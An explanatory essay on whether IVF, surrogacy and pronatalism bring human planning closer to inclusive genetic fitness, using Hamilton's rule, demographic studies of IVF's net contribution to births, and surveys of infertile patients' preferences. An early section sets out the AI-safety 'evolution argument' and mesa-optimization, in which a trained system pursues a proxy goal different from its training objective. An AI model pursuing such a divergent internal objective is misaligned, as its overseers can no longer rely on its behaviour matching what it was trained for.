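# Whether fertility treatment and pronatalism bring human planning back toward evolutionary fitness

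## What would it mean for planning to move people toward fitness?

In-vitro fertilization (IVF) means fertilizing eggs in a laboratory and placing an embryo in a womb. In gestational surrogacy, the embryo is placed in a woman who carries the pregnancy for others and is not the child's genetic mother. Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children, or the movements and policies that promote that view. In all three, people reason, pay and sometimes suffer to have children or to get others to have them.

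IVF and pronatalism are awkward cases for the familiar claim that natural selection shaped the human mind for reproduction and that people have since turned their intelligence to other ends. Some AI safety researchers use this claim as a model of what could go wrong when training produces an intelligent system. Whether IVF or pronatalism counts against it depends on what "fitness" means, and biologists use the word more narrowly than most people do.

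### Fitness and relatedness

Inclusive genetic fitness is how well an individual's genes spread relative to rival genes, through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964. Wild and West (2026) write in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that natural selection leads organisms to look as if something had designed them to maximize this quantity.

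Selection acts on shares and not on headcount. The standard models of population genetics, as Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, explain, follow the proportions of genetic variants and leave their absolute numbers aside. Suppose half of a population carries variant A and half carries variant B, and ignore the complications of sex. If carriers of A leave three surviving children on average and carriers of B leave two, A's share in the next generation is 0.5 × 3 / 2.5, or 60%. Double everyone's births, to six and four, and A still ends at 60%. Cut them to 0.75 and 0.5 and the answer is again 60%, although the population is now shrinking and A's own carriers are becoming fewer. So a baby boom does not by itself raise anybody's fitness, and a fall in births does not by itself lower it. It depends on who has the children. (These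 models have a blind spot, which Smith and colleagues point out: population size comes in from outside, so a population can become less and less fit without the model ever showing it die out.)

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as the number of offspring that a given design of animal will produce on average. Strictly speaking, fitness in this sense doesn't describe one person's family, so a man who has nine children by luck is no fitter for having them. Calling a single act good for fitness is shorthand for saying that acts of that kind tend to leave more copies of the actor's genes.

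Relatedness, written *r*, is the share of genes two individuals have in common by recent descent. It is 1/2 for parent and child and for full siblings, 1/4 for aunt and niece, 1/8 for first cousins and about 0 for strangers, even though any two humans have nearly identical genomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that it doesn't matter that chimpanzees share about 95% of a person's genes, because only the variants on which members of a breeding population differ can become more or less common. A stranger's extra child is no more likely than anyone else to carry a person's particular variants, so on average it doesn't change how common they are. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, therefore set relatedness to a random member of the population at exactly zero.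 They also offer an economic interpretation, in which an organism should trade its own offspring against another's at the rate *r*.

### Drives, proxies and planning

Selection built drives into animals. These are motivations, such as sexual desire or the urge to care for an infant, that need not refer to genes. A drive is directed at a proxy, something that went along with fitness in past environments. For example, Symons argues that selection could only have equipped men to respond to visible features that reliably tracked a woman's age over a long stretch of the past, not to detect age itself. He adds that women who use contraception typically keep a youthful appearance for much longer than their ancestors did, so appearance no longer indicates age as it once did.

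The textbook example is a liking for sugar, which led people to scarce calories for most of human history and now leads many to eat harmful amounts of food. The liking has not changed, and Symons counts it as an adaptation whether or not it does any good today. Yudkowsky sums up this idea in the title of his essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*.

Some evolutionary scientists have expected people to behave in whatever way would maximize fitness in their present circumstances. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species might express a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides disagreed. They thought this confused the process that built the organism with the organism's psychology. They accepted that behaviour often serves fitness,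 but said it does so because present conditions still resemble past ones in the ways that matter to a particular adaptation. Their position predicts that adaptations will misfire where that resemblance fails, as when people overeat sugar, which Dunbar's rule has trouble explaining.

Planning means choosing actions by reasoning about their consequences, including consequences never met before. This ability has not freed the human mind from old cues, and in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky attributes this to the order in which learning and reasoning evolved. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about distant effects. When the ability to reason arrived, using it to get the rewards that already existed required a far smaller change than rebuilding the mind around the single aim of reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides add that planners also rely on the past when they sort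 new situations, with the help of emotions, into categories shaped by ancestral conditions.

Symons cites an example of planning that worked against fitness. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half of the men smoked when the anthropologist Robert Bailey studied them in the 1980s. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day, for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up food and goods to smoke, and wealthier Efe men were more likely to obtain wives. The smokers planned competently and worked hard to get what they wanted, but probably had fewer descendants as a result.

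### The evolution argument

AI researchers draw on this to argue that a training process that selects an AI system for one result may produce a system that pursues something else. Natural selection favoured genes according to how well they spread, and in humans it produced brains that can plan. But people mostly use those brains to pursue other things, such as sex, food and company, which used to go along with the spread of genes. People then invented contraception and used it widely to have sex without reproducing.

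The terms for this come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. A base optimizer is a search process, such as machine-learning training, that looks for a system that does well by the base objective. If the system it finds is itself an optimizer, that system is called a mesa-optimizer, and its own objective may differ from the base objective. In the paper's toy example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which from its behaviour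 until it meets a blue door.

In the human case, evolution is the base optimizer, inclusive genetic fitness is roughly its objective, and brains are the mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues offer the decision not to have children as a "possible example" of behaviour that does badly by evolution's objective but well by the person's own. In a footnote, they describe the comparison as only an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

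### Three things "toward fitness" can mean

Choosing not to have children illustrates the argument, but going through years of fertility treatment to have them looks like evidence against it. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most people want children and not just sex, and that many will go through IVF to have them, which amounts to skipping the pleasure of sex and going straight to propagating their genes.

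One commenter replied that this uses the wrong criterion. The commenter argued that wanting children is one more motive that selection happened to produce, the same type as the motives behind condoms, only "a little less obviously askew". It often leads people to care intensely for one or two children, when fifteen births and eight survivors would do more for fitness. Another reader doubted the arithmetic, since eight half-starved children might have found no mates. But the reply's main point holds whoever is right about family size. "Toward fitness" can mean three things, any of which can be true without the others: an act causes more genetic descendants than would otherwise exist, a person aims at having children, or a person aims at spreading genes.

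Suppose a student sells sperm to a clinic to cover his rent. Several children result, each carrying half his genes, though he was trying neither to have children nor to spread his genes. A couple who adopt a stranger's baby do aim to have a child, but the adoption doesn't change how many genetic descendants they have. Now suppose a woman reads some evolutionary biology and decides that her genes ought to spread. She doesn't want children, so she gives her savings to her brother in the hope that he will have a larger family. He spends the money on a boat instead, so her plan aimed at fitness without increasing it.

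Her aim is also historically odd. Yudkowsky notes that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that an agent who tried to maximize it without knowing in detail what causes reproductive success would fail badly. The wish for heirs or a continued bloodline is much older and fairly close to her aim, but it is still a wish about family, and a person can hold it without thinking about gene frequencies.

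### Counting descendants

Aims call for evidence about what people want. For consequences, a simple rule will do. Add up the extra surviving children that an act causes, each multiplied by the actor's relatedness to that child. Then subtract the children the actor forgoes because of what the act costs, multiplied in the same way:

$$\text{net effect} = \sum r \times (\text{extra surviving children}) - \sum r \times (\text{children forgone})$$

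This is a version of Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours a trait when *rb* − *c* > 0, where *r* is the actor's relatedness to the recipient, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the actor, with *b* and *c* measured in offspring. An actor's own child therefore counts 1 and a sister's child 1/2. Weighting by relatedness to the child instead halves every figure but doesn't change its sign.

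If a couple have a biological child they would not otherwise have had, and give up no later birth for it, each parent's net effect is 1/2. If the child only replaces one they would have had two years later, the effect is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

If a woman pays for medical care without which her niece would die, the effect is 1/4. If the care instead raises the girl's chance of survival from 50% to 90%, the effect is 0.1. If she saves the niece but has one fewer child herself because of the expense, the sum is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. She would have to save two nieces to break even and three to come out ahead.

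An unrelated child adds 0 to the adopters' fitness, however much love and money they put into raising it, so adoption affects their fitness only through what they give up. A couple who could not have had a biological child lose nothing by adopting, but if a couple adopt instead of having another biological child, each partner's fitness falls by 1/2.

Each child may count only once in an actor's sum, credited to whoever caused its birth or survival. Wild and West work through a case where this rule decides the answer. To illustrate with numbers, suppose a gene leads its carriers to give up two children each so that their siblings can have three more. The net effect is 3/4 − 1 = −1/4, so the gene declines. But the siblings often carry the gene too and help in return. Someone who also credits the carrier with that help adds another 3/4, gets +1/2 and wrongly concludes that the gene will spread.

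The comparison also has to assume that the rest of the population behaves as before. If a policy raised births by the same proportion among carriers of every variant, each parent of an extra child would score 1/2, but no variant's share would change.

The sum also leaves out timing, which can affect how fast a lineage grows. Smith and colleagues describe organisms that give birth at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. They leave two offspring per lifetime, and their lineage grows at a rate of 0.1. If both rates double, they still leave two offspring, but the lineage grows twice as fast.

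A deeper difficulty is that a birth often depends on several people. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts the critics' point that Hamilton's accounting is exact only if effects on reproduction add up and each effect can be assigned to a single actor. A surrogate birth needs both the genetic parents and the woman who carries the child, and there is no natural way to divide it between them. Birch's remedy is to count only the difference an act makes compared with a default. This gives good approximations when the differences are tiny, as between a common gene and a slight mutation of it, but the difference between having a child and not having one is large. Hamilton's accounting should therefore be trusted for the direction and rough size of an effect, but not to forecast gene frequencies.

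### Two views of planning

An agent's divergence here means the gap between what it does and what would best serve the criterion it was selected for. There are two accounts of how planning affects this divergence.

On the default-divergence view, more planning, other things equal, widens the gap between what people do and what would increase their fitness. Human drives are proxies that track fitness only under conditions like those that shaped them, and planners are good at finding new conditions. Most ways of satisfying a drive are not tied to leaving descendants, so the better people are at searching, the more likely they are to find one that leaves none. Contraception is the standard example.

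On the amplifier view, planning makes people better at pursuing the drives they already have and their reflective values. Reflective values are aims a person endorses after thinking about them, such as a religious duty to have children or a wish to live for one's work. A couple who want sex without a baby will plan to use contraception, and a couple who want a baby but cannot conceive will plan to visit a fertility clinic. Whether planning moves people toward or away from fitness would then depend on what they wanted before they began to plan.

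## How much does IVF add to the number of children people have?

IVF gives some couples children they could not otherwise have had. But other couples who use it would have conceived without help if they had kept trying, and some people may put off having children because they expect to be able to use IVF later. So counting the babies born through IVF does not show how many children it adds.

### What treatment involves

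A round of treatment, called a cycle, begins with about ten days of hormone injections, which make the ovaries ripen several eggs instead of the usual one. A doctor then collects the eggs with a needle, usually under sedation. In ordinary IVF, laboratory staff leave the eggs overnight with prepared sperm, which allows a sort of natural selection among the sperm, according to *Sperm Selection for ICSI*. In intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), a technician injects a single sperm into each egg, which can work even when the man has few healthy sperm. European clinics now use ICSI more than twice as often as ordinary IVF.

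The embryos grow in an incubator for several days, and some clinics take a few cells from each for genetic testing. A doctor then places an embryo in the womb through a thin tube, and the clinic freezes any others that look healthy. A patient who later uses a frozen embryo avoids another egg collection, though registries count the transfer as a separate cycle.

The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) collects figures from most of Europe. Its *More than 1.15 million fertility treatment cycles reported across Europe* reports that in 2023 clinics recorded 1,760 cases of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome (0.18% of cycles), in which the ovaries overreact to the hormones used in treatment. Clinics also recorded 965 cases of bleeding, 218 infections and four maternal deaths, and probably missed some complications.

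Most IVF cycles fail, and success rates fall sharply with age. In the UK in 2024, 38% of embryos transferred to patients aged 18 to 34 led to a birth, compared with 8% at ages 43 and 44, according to the national fertility regulator's report *Fertility treatment 2024* (HFEA, 2026). Those figures leave out cycles that never reach a transfer. Georgina Chambers, who directs Australia's national perinatal statistics unit, counts from the start of a cycle and gives a live birth rate of about 30% at age 35, 15% at 40 and 10% at 42, according to *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025). Patients older than 45 often can't use their own eggs, according to *Many IVF Clinics Set Age Limits. Doctors and Policymakers Are Pushing Back* (Ducharme, 2026).

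Patients can try again if a cycle fails. If cycles were independent and succeeded at Chambers's rates, three of them would give a 35-year-old a 66% chance of a baby (1 − 0.7³), a 40-year-old 39% and a 42-year-old 27%. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because patients get older between attempts and a failed cycle suggests that later ones are less likely to work.

Clinics in the US and Japan carry out several IVF cycles for each birth. US clinics reported 449,772 cycles in 2024, of which 97,549 ended in a live birth, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's announcement *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). That is about 4.6 cycles per live birth, although some patients were only freezing eggs or embryos for later. Japan's clinics carried out 6.6 cycles for every newborn in 2023. Their patients were 37.3 years old on average, and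 women aged 40 or over accounted for more than a third of the cycles, according to *Assisted Reproductive Technology in Japan*.

The cost to patients depends mostly on where they live. ESHRE's *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* describes a comparison of 22 countries and regions that estimated how much a household pays on average, after subsidies, for one IVF baby. The estimate was 13% of a median household's annual after-tax income in Israel and 825% in most of Africa. Even in Britain, which has a public health service, the state paid for only 28% of cycles in 2024.

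IVF is planning in a strong sense. Patients follow a schedule of injections and operations, often for years, to have a child, though they may never succeed. Nothing like it existed in the environments where human drives evolved.

### How many babies

Adamson, Creighton and colleagues (2025), in *How many infants have been born with the help of assisted reproductive technology?*, estimated that between 10 and 13 million babies were born worldwide through IVF and its variants from 1978, when the first was born, to 2018. Chambers, a co-author, adds 3 to 4 million for the years since, for a total of between 13 and 17 million by 2024.

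According to ESHRE, IVF accounted for nearly 12% of recent births in South Korea and Spain and 9.3% in Japan. The share is about 6% in Australia and was about 5% in Norway in 2022, according to *Statistical methods to disentangle genetic effects influencing infertility and early fetal viability*. In the UK it reached 3.2% in 2024, more than double the share twenty years earlier. ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025) puts the American share at 2.6% for 2023, and the number of American IVF babies passed 100,000 the following year. In Brazil, India and South-east Asia, where having a baby through IVF costs a typical household two or three years' income, the share is 0.2% to 0.4%.

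A share of one year's births doesn't say how many children people end up with. For that, demographers use completed fertility, the number of children that women born in a given period have had by the end of their reproductive years. Lazzari, Potančoková and colleagues (2023), in *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility*, estimated IVF's part in it for Australia, where public insurance covers about two-thirds of the cost of an unlimited number of cycles. For each age *x*, they multiplied the proportion of women who had treatment, *t*, by the proportion of treated women who had a baby as a result, *s*, and added up the results:

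$$\text{IVF births per woman} = \sum_{x=15}^{49} t(x)\, s(x)$$

IVF accounted for 2.1% of the children of women born in 1968, who had finished having children. For women born in 1986, the projected share ranges from 4.7%, if nothing changed after 2017, to 5.7%, if all patients over 40 did as well as those who use donated or frozen eggs. The lower figure is about 0.1 children per woman, which raises the average from roughly 1.8 to 1.9.

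IVF matters more to women who start having children late. By age 30, Australian women born in 1986 had averaged about a quarter of a child fewer than those born in 1968. In the projection that Lazzari and colleagues consider most plausible, the 1986 group recovers 59% of that shortfall later in life, compared with 24% without IVF.

Figures for single years elsewhere are similar or smaller. IVF accounted for 2.9% of Italy's total fertility rate in 2022, according to *The contribution of medically assisted reproduction to total, age-, and parity-specific fertility*. Kocourková, Šťastná and Burcin (2023) found in *The influence of the increasing use of assisted reproduction technologies* that Czechia's rate in 2020 would have been 1.65 instead of 1.71 without IVF births.

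### Births that would have happened anyway

The Australian projections count every IVF birth as an additional birth. Lazzari and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates IVF's effect, because infertility is usually defined medically as a year of trying without success, and conception is often still possible without treatment.

*Spontaneous Conception in Couples Who Need Assisted Reproduction Technology Treatment* (Ben Shlomo, Kamisa and Benesh Raviv, 2026) collects studies of patients who conceived without treatment. Among 5,962 couples waiting to start IVF, about 9% conceived naturally within a year, as did 25% of those whose infertility had no known cause. In another group of 888 couples, a quarter conceived naturally between cycles. In a French survey of 814 couples who had left IVF without a baby, 24% later had one naturally, though couples who had a baby may have been more likely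 to respond. But none of 166 couples in which the man's semen contained no sperm conceived while waiting for donor insemination, and neither did any of 75 women with both fallopian tubes blocked after their IVF had failed.

To find IVF's net contribution, one has to compare a world with IVF to a world without it. Granholm, Cantineau and colleagues (2026) simulated this comparison in *Microsimulation reveals that medically assisted reproduction is unlikely to compensate for cohort fertility decline*. Their model followed a million imaginary Dutch women, month by month, from age 15 to 55. The women found partners, separated, used contraception, tried for children and sometimes failed, at rates taken from surveys, clinics and population registers for women born between 1974 and 1984. The model covered only births to couples living together. Some women who had tried for a year without success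 then had either IVF or insemination, a simpler procedure in which a doctor places sperm in the womb.

With treatment available, the women had an average of 1.735 children, of which 0.064 came from treatment. When Granholm and colleagues ran the model again without treatment, the average fell only to 1.692. Treatment therefore added a net 0.043 children per woman, or 2.5%, and about a third of the births from treatment would have happened anyway.

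That one-third reduction may be too large for IVF alone. In the model, insemination produced roughly a third of the treatment births but added almost nothing to completed fertility, though Granholm and colleagues are unsure of this result. They cite Danish and Norwegian estimates that cover only IVF and its variants. Depending on the assumptions, the Danish estimate cut IVF's apparent contribution by 15% to 50%, and the Norwegian one by 35% to 52%.

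Estimates of how many children IVF adds also depend heavily on how researchers treat a naturally conceived child who follows an IVF baby. Goisis, Chanfreau and Kravdal, in *The growing role of ART in fertility rates in Norway*, point out that the couple may never have needed IVF, in which case the first baby shouldn't count as a gain, or the IVF pregnancy may have helped to overcome their infertility, in which case both children should count. They recommend working with a range of scenarios. About 20% of couples have a naturally conceived child after a successful IVF birth, according to a pooled analysis that Ben Shlomo and colleagues report.

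### One couple's sum

IVF can add more children for the people who need it than an average over the whole population shows. For example, a couple might both be 35 and unable to have children without IVF because the woman's fallopian tubes are blocked. If they have one child through IVF, with her egg and his sperm, the net effect for each parent is 1/2, which is one extra child multiplied by the parent's relatedness to that child. A second child from a frozen embryo would bring it to 1.

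They can't know beforehand whether treatment will work. With a 66% chance of a baby from three cycles, the expected effect for each of them is 0.66 × 1/2 = 0.33. If they were 42, the chance would be 27% and the expected effect would be 0.27 × 1/2, or about 0.14. If they were 35 but had unexplained infertility, with a 25% chance of conceiving over the same period without treatment, it would be (0.66 − 0.25) × 1/2, or about 0.2.

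Suppose the woman would otherwise have given the money for IVF to her sister, who would certainly have had one more child because of it. A niece counts 1/4, so IVF at 35 still adds 0.08 more to the woman's fitness than the gift would, but at 42 it adds 0.11 less. Her husband is not related to the niece, so his figure stays at 0.14. An older patient with a willing sister may therefore do more for her own fitness by giving her the money, though IVF may well be the patient's best way to become a mother.

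IVF's effect on fitness also depends on whose eggs and sperm the clinic uses. In the UK, 81% of IVF babies born in 2024 came from the patient's own eggs and her partner's sperm. Another 13% came from her eggs and a donor's sperm, and 5% from a donor's eggs and her partner's sperm. A patient who gives birth using a donor's egg has a child to raise, but the net effect on her own fitness is 0 because the child doesn't inherit her genes.

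### Waiting because treatment exists

People who expect IVF to work may take less care to avoid needing it. Goisis and colleagues suggest that some couples see IVF as insurance, and that those who overestimate its success rates will end up with fewer children. Chambers makes the same point about people who believe that IVF can readily solve infertility at any age.

Some evidence of this comes from Israel, where the state pays for IVF up to age 45. Granholm and colleagues cite research suggesting that free IVF may have led women there to marry and have children later, because it made them think they could conceive for longer.

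Granholm and colleagues used the Dutch model to test the effect of delay by having simulated women first move in with a partner one, three or five years later than in reality. They also assumed that every infertile woman who still wanted a child received treatment, with no upper age limit.

| Delay in first living with a partner | Average age at first birth | Change in completed fertility | Share of births from treatment |
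|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | none | 5.5% |
| 1 year | 29.8 | −0.02 | 5.9% |
| 3 years | 31.6 | −0.08 | 7.0% |
| 5 years | 33.4 | −0.16 | 8.0% |

As women started having children later, the share of babies born through treatment rose while the total number of babies fell. A country's rising IVF share can therefore be a sign that people are having fewer children than if they had started earlier. Leridon estimates in *Effects of first birth postponement and assisted reproductive technology on completed fertility* that a four-year delay reduces births by about 0.2 children per woman, and that IVF could restore no more than 0.05 even in an extreme scenario.

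But most of this delay has other causes, such as longer education, careers and the difficulty of finding a partner, and only the part that IVF encourages should be counted against it. IVF's net contribution in the Netherlands was 0.043 children per woman. Based on the figures in the table, the availability of IVF would have to make the average woman start her family one to three years later to cancel that gain. The Israeli evidence makes some offsetting delay plausible, but if the delay were only a few months, IVF would still increase the number of children overall.

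Egg freezing is an explicit form of this insurance. A woman freezes her eggs while she is younger, and her chance of having a baby with them later depends largely on her age when they were frozen. About 700 patients froze eggs in the UK in 2014, and 5,580 did in 2024. Suppose a woman freezes eggs at 33 because she has no partner, and at 41 uses them to have a child she couldn't have conceived otherwise. Her net effect is 1/2. If she instead had a willing partner at 33, delayed having a child because she had frozen eggs, and then found that none of them produced a baby, it is −1/2. Both women planned to have a child later, and the number of patients doesn't show which case is more common.

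### What public money buys

In the 22-country comparison, halving what patients pay out of pocket was associated with 2.67 times as many IVF births. But countries differ in many other ways, including wealth, the age at which people start families and attitudes to treatment, so a country that halved what patients pay might not see the same increase. The lead author also works for a company that automates IVF laboratories.

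Even at face value, the figure applies only to IVF births. If 3 of every 100 babies in a country come from IVF, multiplying IVF births by 2.67 would add about 5 more. If a third of those 5 would have been born anyway, the country gains a little over 3 babies for every 100 it had before.

The Dutch model suggests that more generous funding has a limited effect. Raising the number of IVF cycles covered by insurance from none to six added about 0.05 children per woman. Most of the gain came from the early cycles, and almost none came after the fourth. Changing the maximum age for treatment between 40 and 46 made no noticeable difference, because few treatments succeed at those ages. Chambers thinks IVF is good at resolving childlessness, especially when patients start young, but is "not a particularly effective pronatalist policy".

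In the United States, politicians have nonetheless linked IVF to the birth rate. According to Reed Smith's *Federal agencies propose fertility care as limited excepted benefits*, President Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 aimed at making IVF more affordable, and announced that October that federal departments would clarify how employers could offer fertility benefits. The Federal Register's *Excepted Fertility Benefits* (2026), a rule proposed in May 2026, would let employers offer fertility cover as a separate benefit, exempt from many of the rules for ordinary health insurance. The benefit would have a lifetime limit of $120,000, according to HCAMag's *Feds propose new fertility benefits category, capping IVF coverage at $120,000*. In the Department of Labor's announcement, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented the measure as a response to declining birth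 rates.

The proposal would allow employers to offer this cover but not require them to. Milligan (2026), in *Trump and the GOP Have Quietly Broken Their Big Promises on IVF*, argues that Republicans have retreated from their 2024 promises and that many now oppose IVF. The Dutch results give little reason to expect even a much stronger measure to have a large effect on American births.

### Passing on infertility

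Before fertility treatment existed, people whose genes left them unable to conceive usually didn't pass those genes on. Now IVF lets some of them have children, who can inherit those genes. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* describes the possibility that these children will also have trouble conceiving and depend on treatment themselves.

The clearest cases involve men who produce so few sperm that none reach the semen. Surgeons can find sperm in the testicles of about half of these men, according to *Genetic Factors of Non-Obstructive Azoospermia*, and a technician can then inject the sperm into eggs. Some of these men are missing a piece of the Y chromosome. A son will lack the same piece because he gets his Y chromosome from his father, while a daughter gets no Y chromosome and is unaffected.

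Suppose such a man has one child through sperm injection, in a society where people have two children each on average. A daughter can expect to have two children. A son will need treatment himself, and if that halves the number of children he can expect, he will have one. The man can therefore expect 1.5 grandchildren, or 1 if treatment is no longer available when a son needs it. Without treatment he would have had none. Inherited infertility reduces the gain from treatment, but can't turn it into a loss for someone who had no other way to have children.

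*Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology* argues that medicine in general has relaxed natural selection, so harmful mutations are likely to accumulate over generations and gradually reduce the population's fertility. It says this is not an immediate threat as long as medical technology keeps pace. That condition matters because a lineage that can reproduce only with a clinic's help will end if the clinics close.

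Several things limit how much IVF spreads inherited infertility. Much of the growth in treatment comes from people having children later, and a woman who needs IVF because she is 41 has no particular defect to pass on. Birth control has also weakened selection for the ability to conceive, because a very fertile couple who want one child will usually stop at one. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* lists signs that people may be finding it harder to conceive, such as longer waits for pregnancy and poorer semen, but does not present them as definitive.

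Treatment might also do some damage. Children conceived by sperm injection have chromosome abnormalities about 1% of the time, against 0.2% for naturally conceived children, and one possible explanation is faulty sperm production in the fathers. *In vitro fertilization induces reproductive changes in male mouse offspring* reports that IVF affected reproduction in male offspring and had effects in later generations. Mice are an imperfect guide to humans, and the oldest people conceived by IVF are only in their forties. If something similar happens in humans, IVF patients would have fewer grandchildren even if no gene for infertility were involved.

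### Choosing among embryos

A couple with several embryos can choose which to use first. The most common genetic test counts chromosomes, because an embryo with too many or too few usually fails to implant or miscarries. In Latin America, the number of egg collections that led to genetic testing grew 2.6-fold in six years, according to *Assisted reproductive technologies in Latin America*. Among patients using their own eggs, testing was associated with more deliveries per embryo transfer and fewer miscarriages.

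More deliveries per transfer need not mean more children, though. Suppose a couple has four embryos, two of which could become babies. With a perfect test, the clinic would transfer a good one first. Without it, the couple would need 1.67 transfers on average to have their first baby, trying the embryos one at a time in random order, but they could still have the same two children. Testing saves them time and perhaps a miscarriage, which can matter a lot at 41. But real tests make mistakes, and if the clinic discards a good embryo because of a wrong result, the couple loses a possible child. ASRM considers the value of routine chromosome screening unclear.

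Other tests look for a specific disease that runs in the family. Whether avoiding the disease raises the parents' fitness depends largely on when it appears. If a disease kills in infancy, choosing an embryo without it can give the parents a child who lives long enough to have children. Huntington's disease usually appears in middle age, after most people who will have children have had them, so avoiding it greatly benefits the child but does little to increase the number of grandchildren.

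Some companies also offer scores for the risk of common diseases, or for traits such as height and intelligence. Each parent passes on half of their genes whichever embryo they choose, so the choice can affect their fitness only through how well the child survives and how many children it has. Parents who pick the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence probably hope for a child who does well at school. But highly educated women tend to have children later, as Granholm and colleagues note, and later starts mean smaller families. Someone screening purely for fitness would choose the embryo likely to grow up to have the most children, even if that child was also likely to be short-sighted and do badly in exams.

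## Do people want genetic descendants or a child to raise?

Infertile couples sometimes have to choose between passing on their genes and raising a child, whereas for most parents one pregnancy does both. They can keep trying with their own eggs and sperm, adopt, or turn to donor conception, in which the sperm, egg or embryo comes from someone who will not raise the child. The options they accept, and how long they hold out for a child with their own genes, are good evidence of whether they are planning for genetic descendants or for a child to raise.

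### What patients say they would accept

Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 heterosexual couples within a month of their first consultation at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. About half replied, 104 women and 91 men. Of these, 98% preferred a child genetically related to both partners, but some held to this much more firmly than others.

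| How much the genetic tie matters | Women, own tie | Men, own tie | Women, partner's tie | Men, partner's tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial: wants only such a child | 30% | 42% | 36% | 51% |
| Important: probably wouldn't want any other | 32% | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Preferable: would consider another | 36% | 26% | 30% | 22% |
| Not important | 3% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Two-thirds of respondents either ruled out a child who wasn't genetically theirs or didn't think they would want one. The other third would at least consider it.

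The questionnaire had no separate questions about donor eggs, donor sperm, donor embryos and adoption, but the answers put rough limits on how many couples would accept them. For egg donation, the woman must accept a child without her genes and the man must accept a child without his partner's. Only 23% of the men were open to that, so at most about a quarter of these couples were ready for egg donation. At most 27% were ready for sperm donation, because only that share of men were open to a child without their own genes. A donated embryo requires all of these concessions at once, so even fewer couples would have agreed to one.

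These people were at the start of treatment, and about 95% of them had no reason to think they couldn't have a genetic child. The five women who did have a reason thought having a genetic child was less important. Five is too few to show that people's preferences weaken as their chances fall, but interviews also suggest this. Some of the American patients in *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment* rejected donors outright, while others wanted to try their own eggs and sperm first and were open to donors if that failed.

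The preference also varies between groups. In the Belgian survey, it was stronger among people without a university degree. Hendriks and colleagues cite earlier surveys of the general public in which 35% of Swedes and 78% of Canadians considered a genetic tie between parents and children important. A gap that wide suggests that culture, or the wording of the question, strongly influences the answer.

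People answering a questionnaire of this kind can rate everything as important. Stated-choice studies avoid this problem by asking patients to choose between imaginary treatments that differ in several ways, which shows what they would give up to get something else. In the studies covered by *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking medical assistance for infertility*, the chance of pregnancy often mattered only slightly more than safety, and it never mattered more than risks to the child's health. This suggests concern for the child, but someone who mainly wanted many descendants might choose similarly, because a healthy child is more likely to grow up and have children.

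### Why they want a genetic child

Hendriks and colleagues also asked their respondents to rate 30 reasons for wanting a genetic child. The researchers sorted the reasons into 11 groups and scored them from 0 to 10, where 3.3 means "slightly important" and 6.7 means "important".

Experiencing a natural process scored highest, at 6.1. This group of reasons included conceiving through sex, having a child who represents the union of the couple, feeling that it is natural to look after one's own offspring, and wanting to be sure that a genetic child was impossible before considering anything else. Next came avoiding legal uncertainty or interference from a genetic parent (4.4) and protecting the couple's relationship (4.3). Passing on one's genes scored 3.5, about the same as expecting a better bond with the child. That score probably overstates the interest in genes, because the group also included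 wanting to recognize oneself in the child and wanting to know that one is fertile.

However, people can't always report why they want something. If selection had given humans a direct liking for their own offspring, they might well experience it as a preference for what is natural, without thinking about genes. The scores are therefore better evidence of people's conscious aims than of where those aims came from.

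Respondents also rated their reasons for wanting any child, and stated whether a child who wasn't genetically theirs could satisfy them. Almost half thought they would need a genetic child to satisfy at least one of the reasons to do with a child's well-being, such as being a good parent or giving a child love and affection. Almost half thought the same about experiencing a child's love or the special bond between parent and child. Among those who thought so, these were the most important reasons, with scores of 7.9 and 7.8. Many people who insist on a genetic child may therefore do so because they expect to love another child less, or to be loved less. That expectation could be wrong. Hendriks and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how badly they will react to bad news, and they suggest finding out whether non-genetic parents really do miss out.

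Both men and women cared more about their partner's genetic tie to the child than about their own. A man's relatedness to his child is 1/2 whether the egg comes from his partner or a donor, so if he only wanted to spread his genes, egg donation should hardly trouble him. Yet 77% of the men called their partner's tie crucial or important, compared with 73% for their own. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that patients may overestimate how much their partner values a genetic tie, or may want to make sure their partner stays committed to the child. A committed second parent could increase fitness. But the simplest explanation is the one respondents gave, that they wanted a child who came from both of them.

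### Own eggs, then a donor, then adoption

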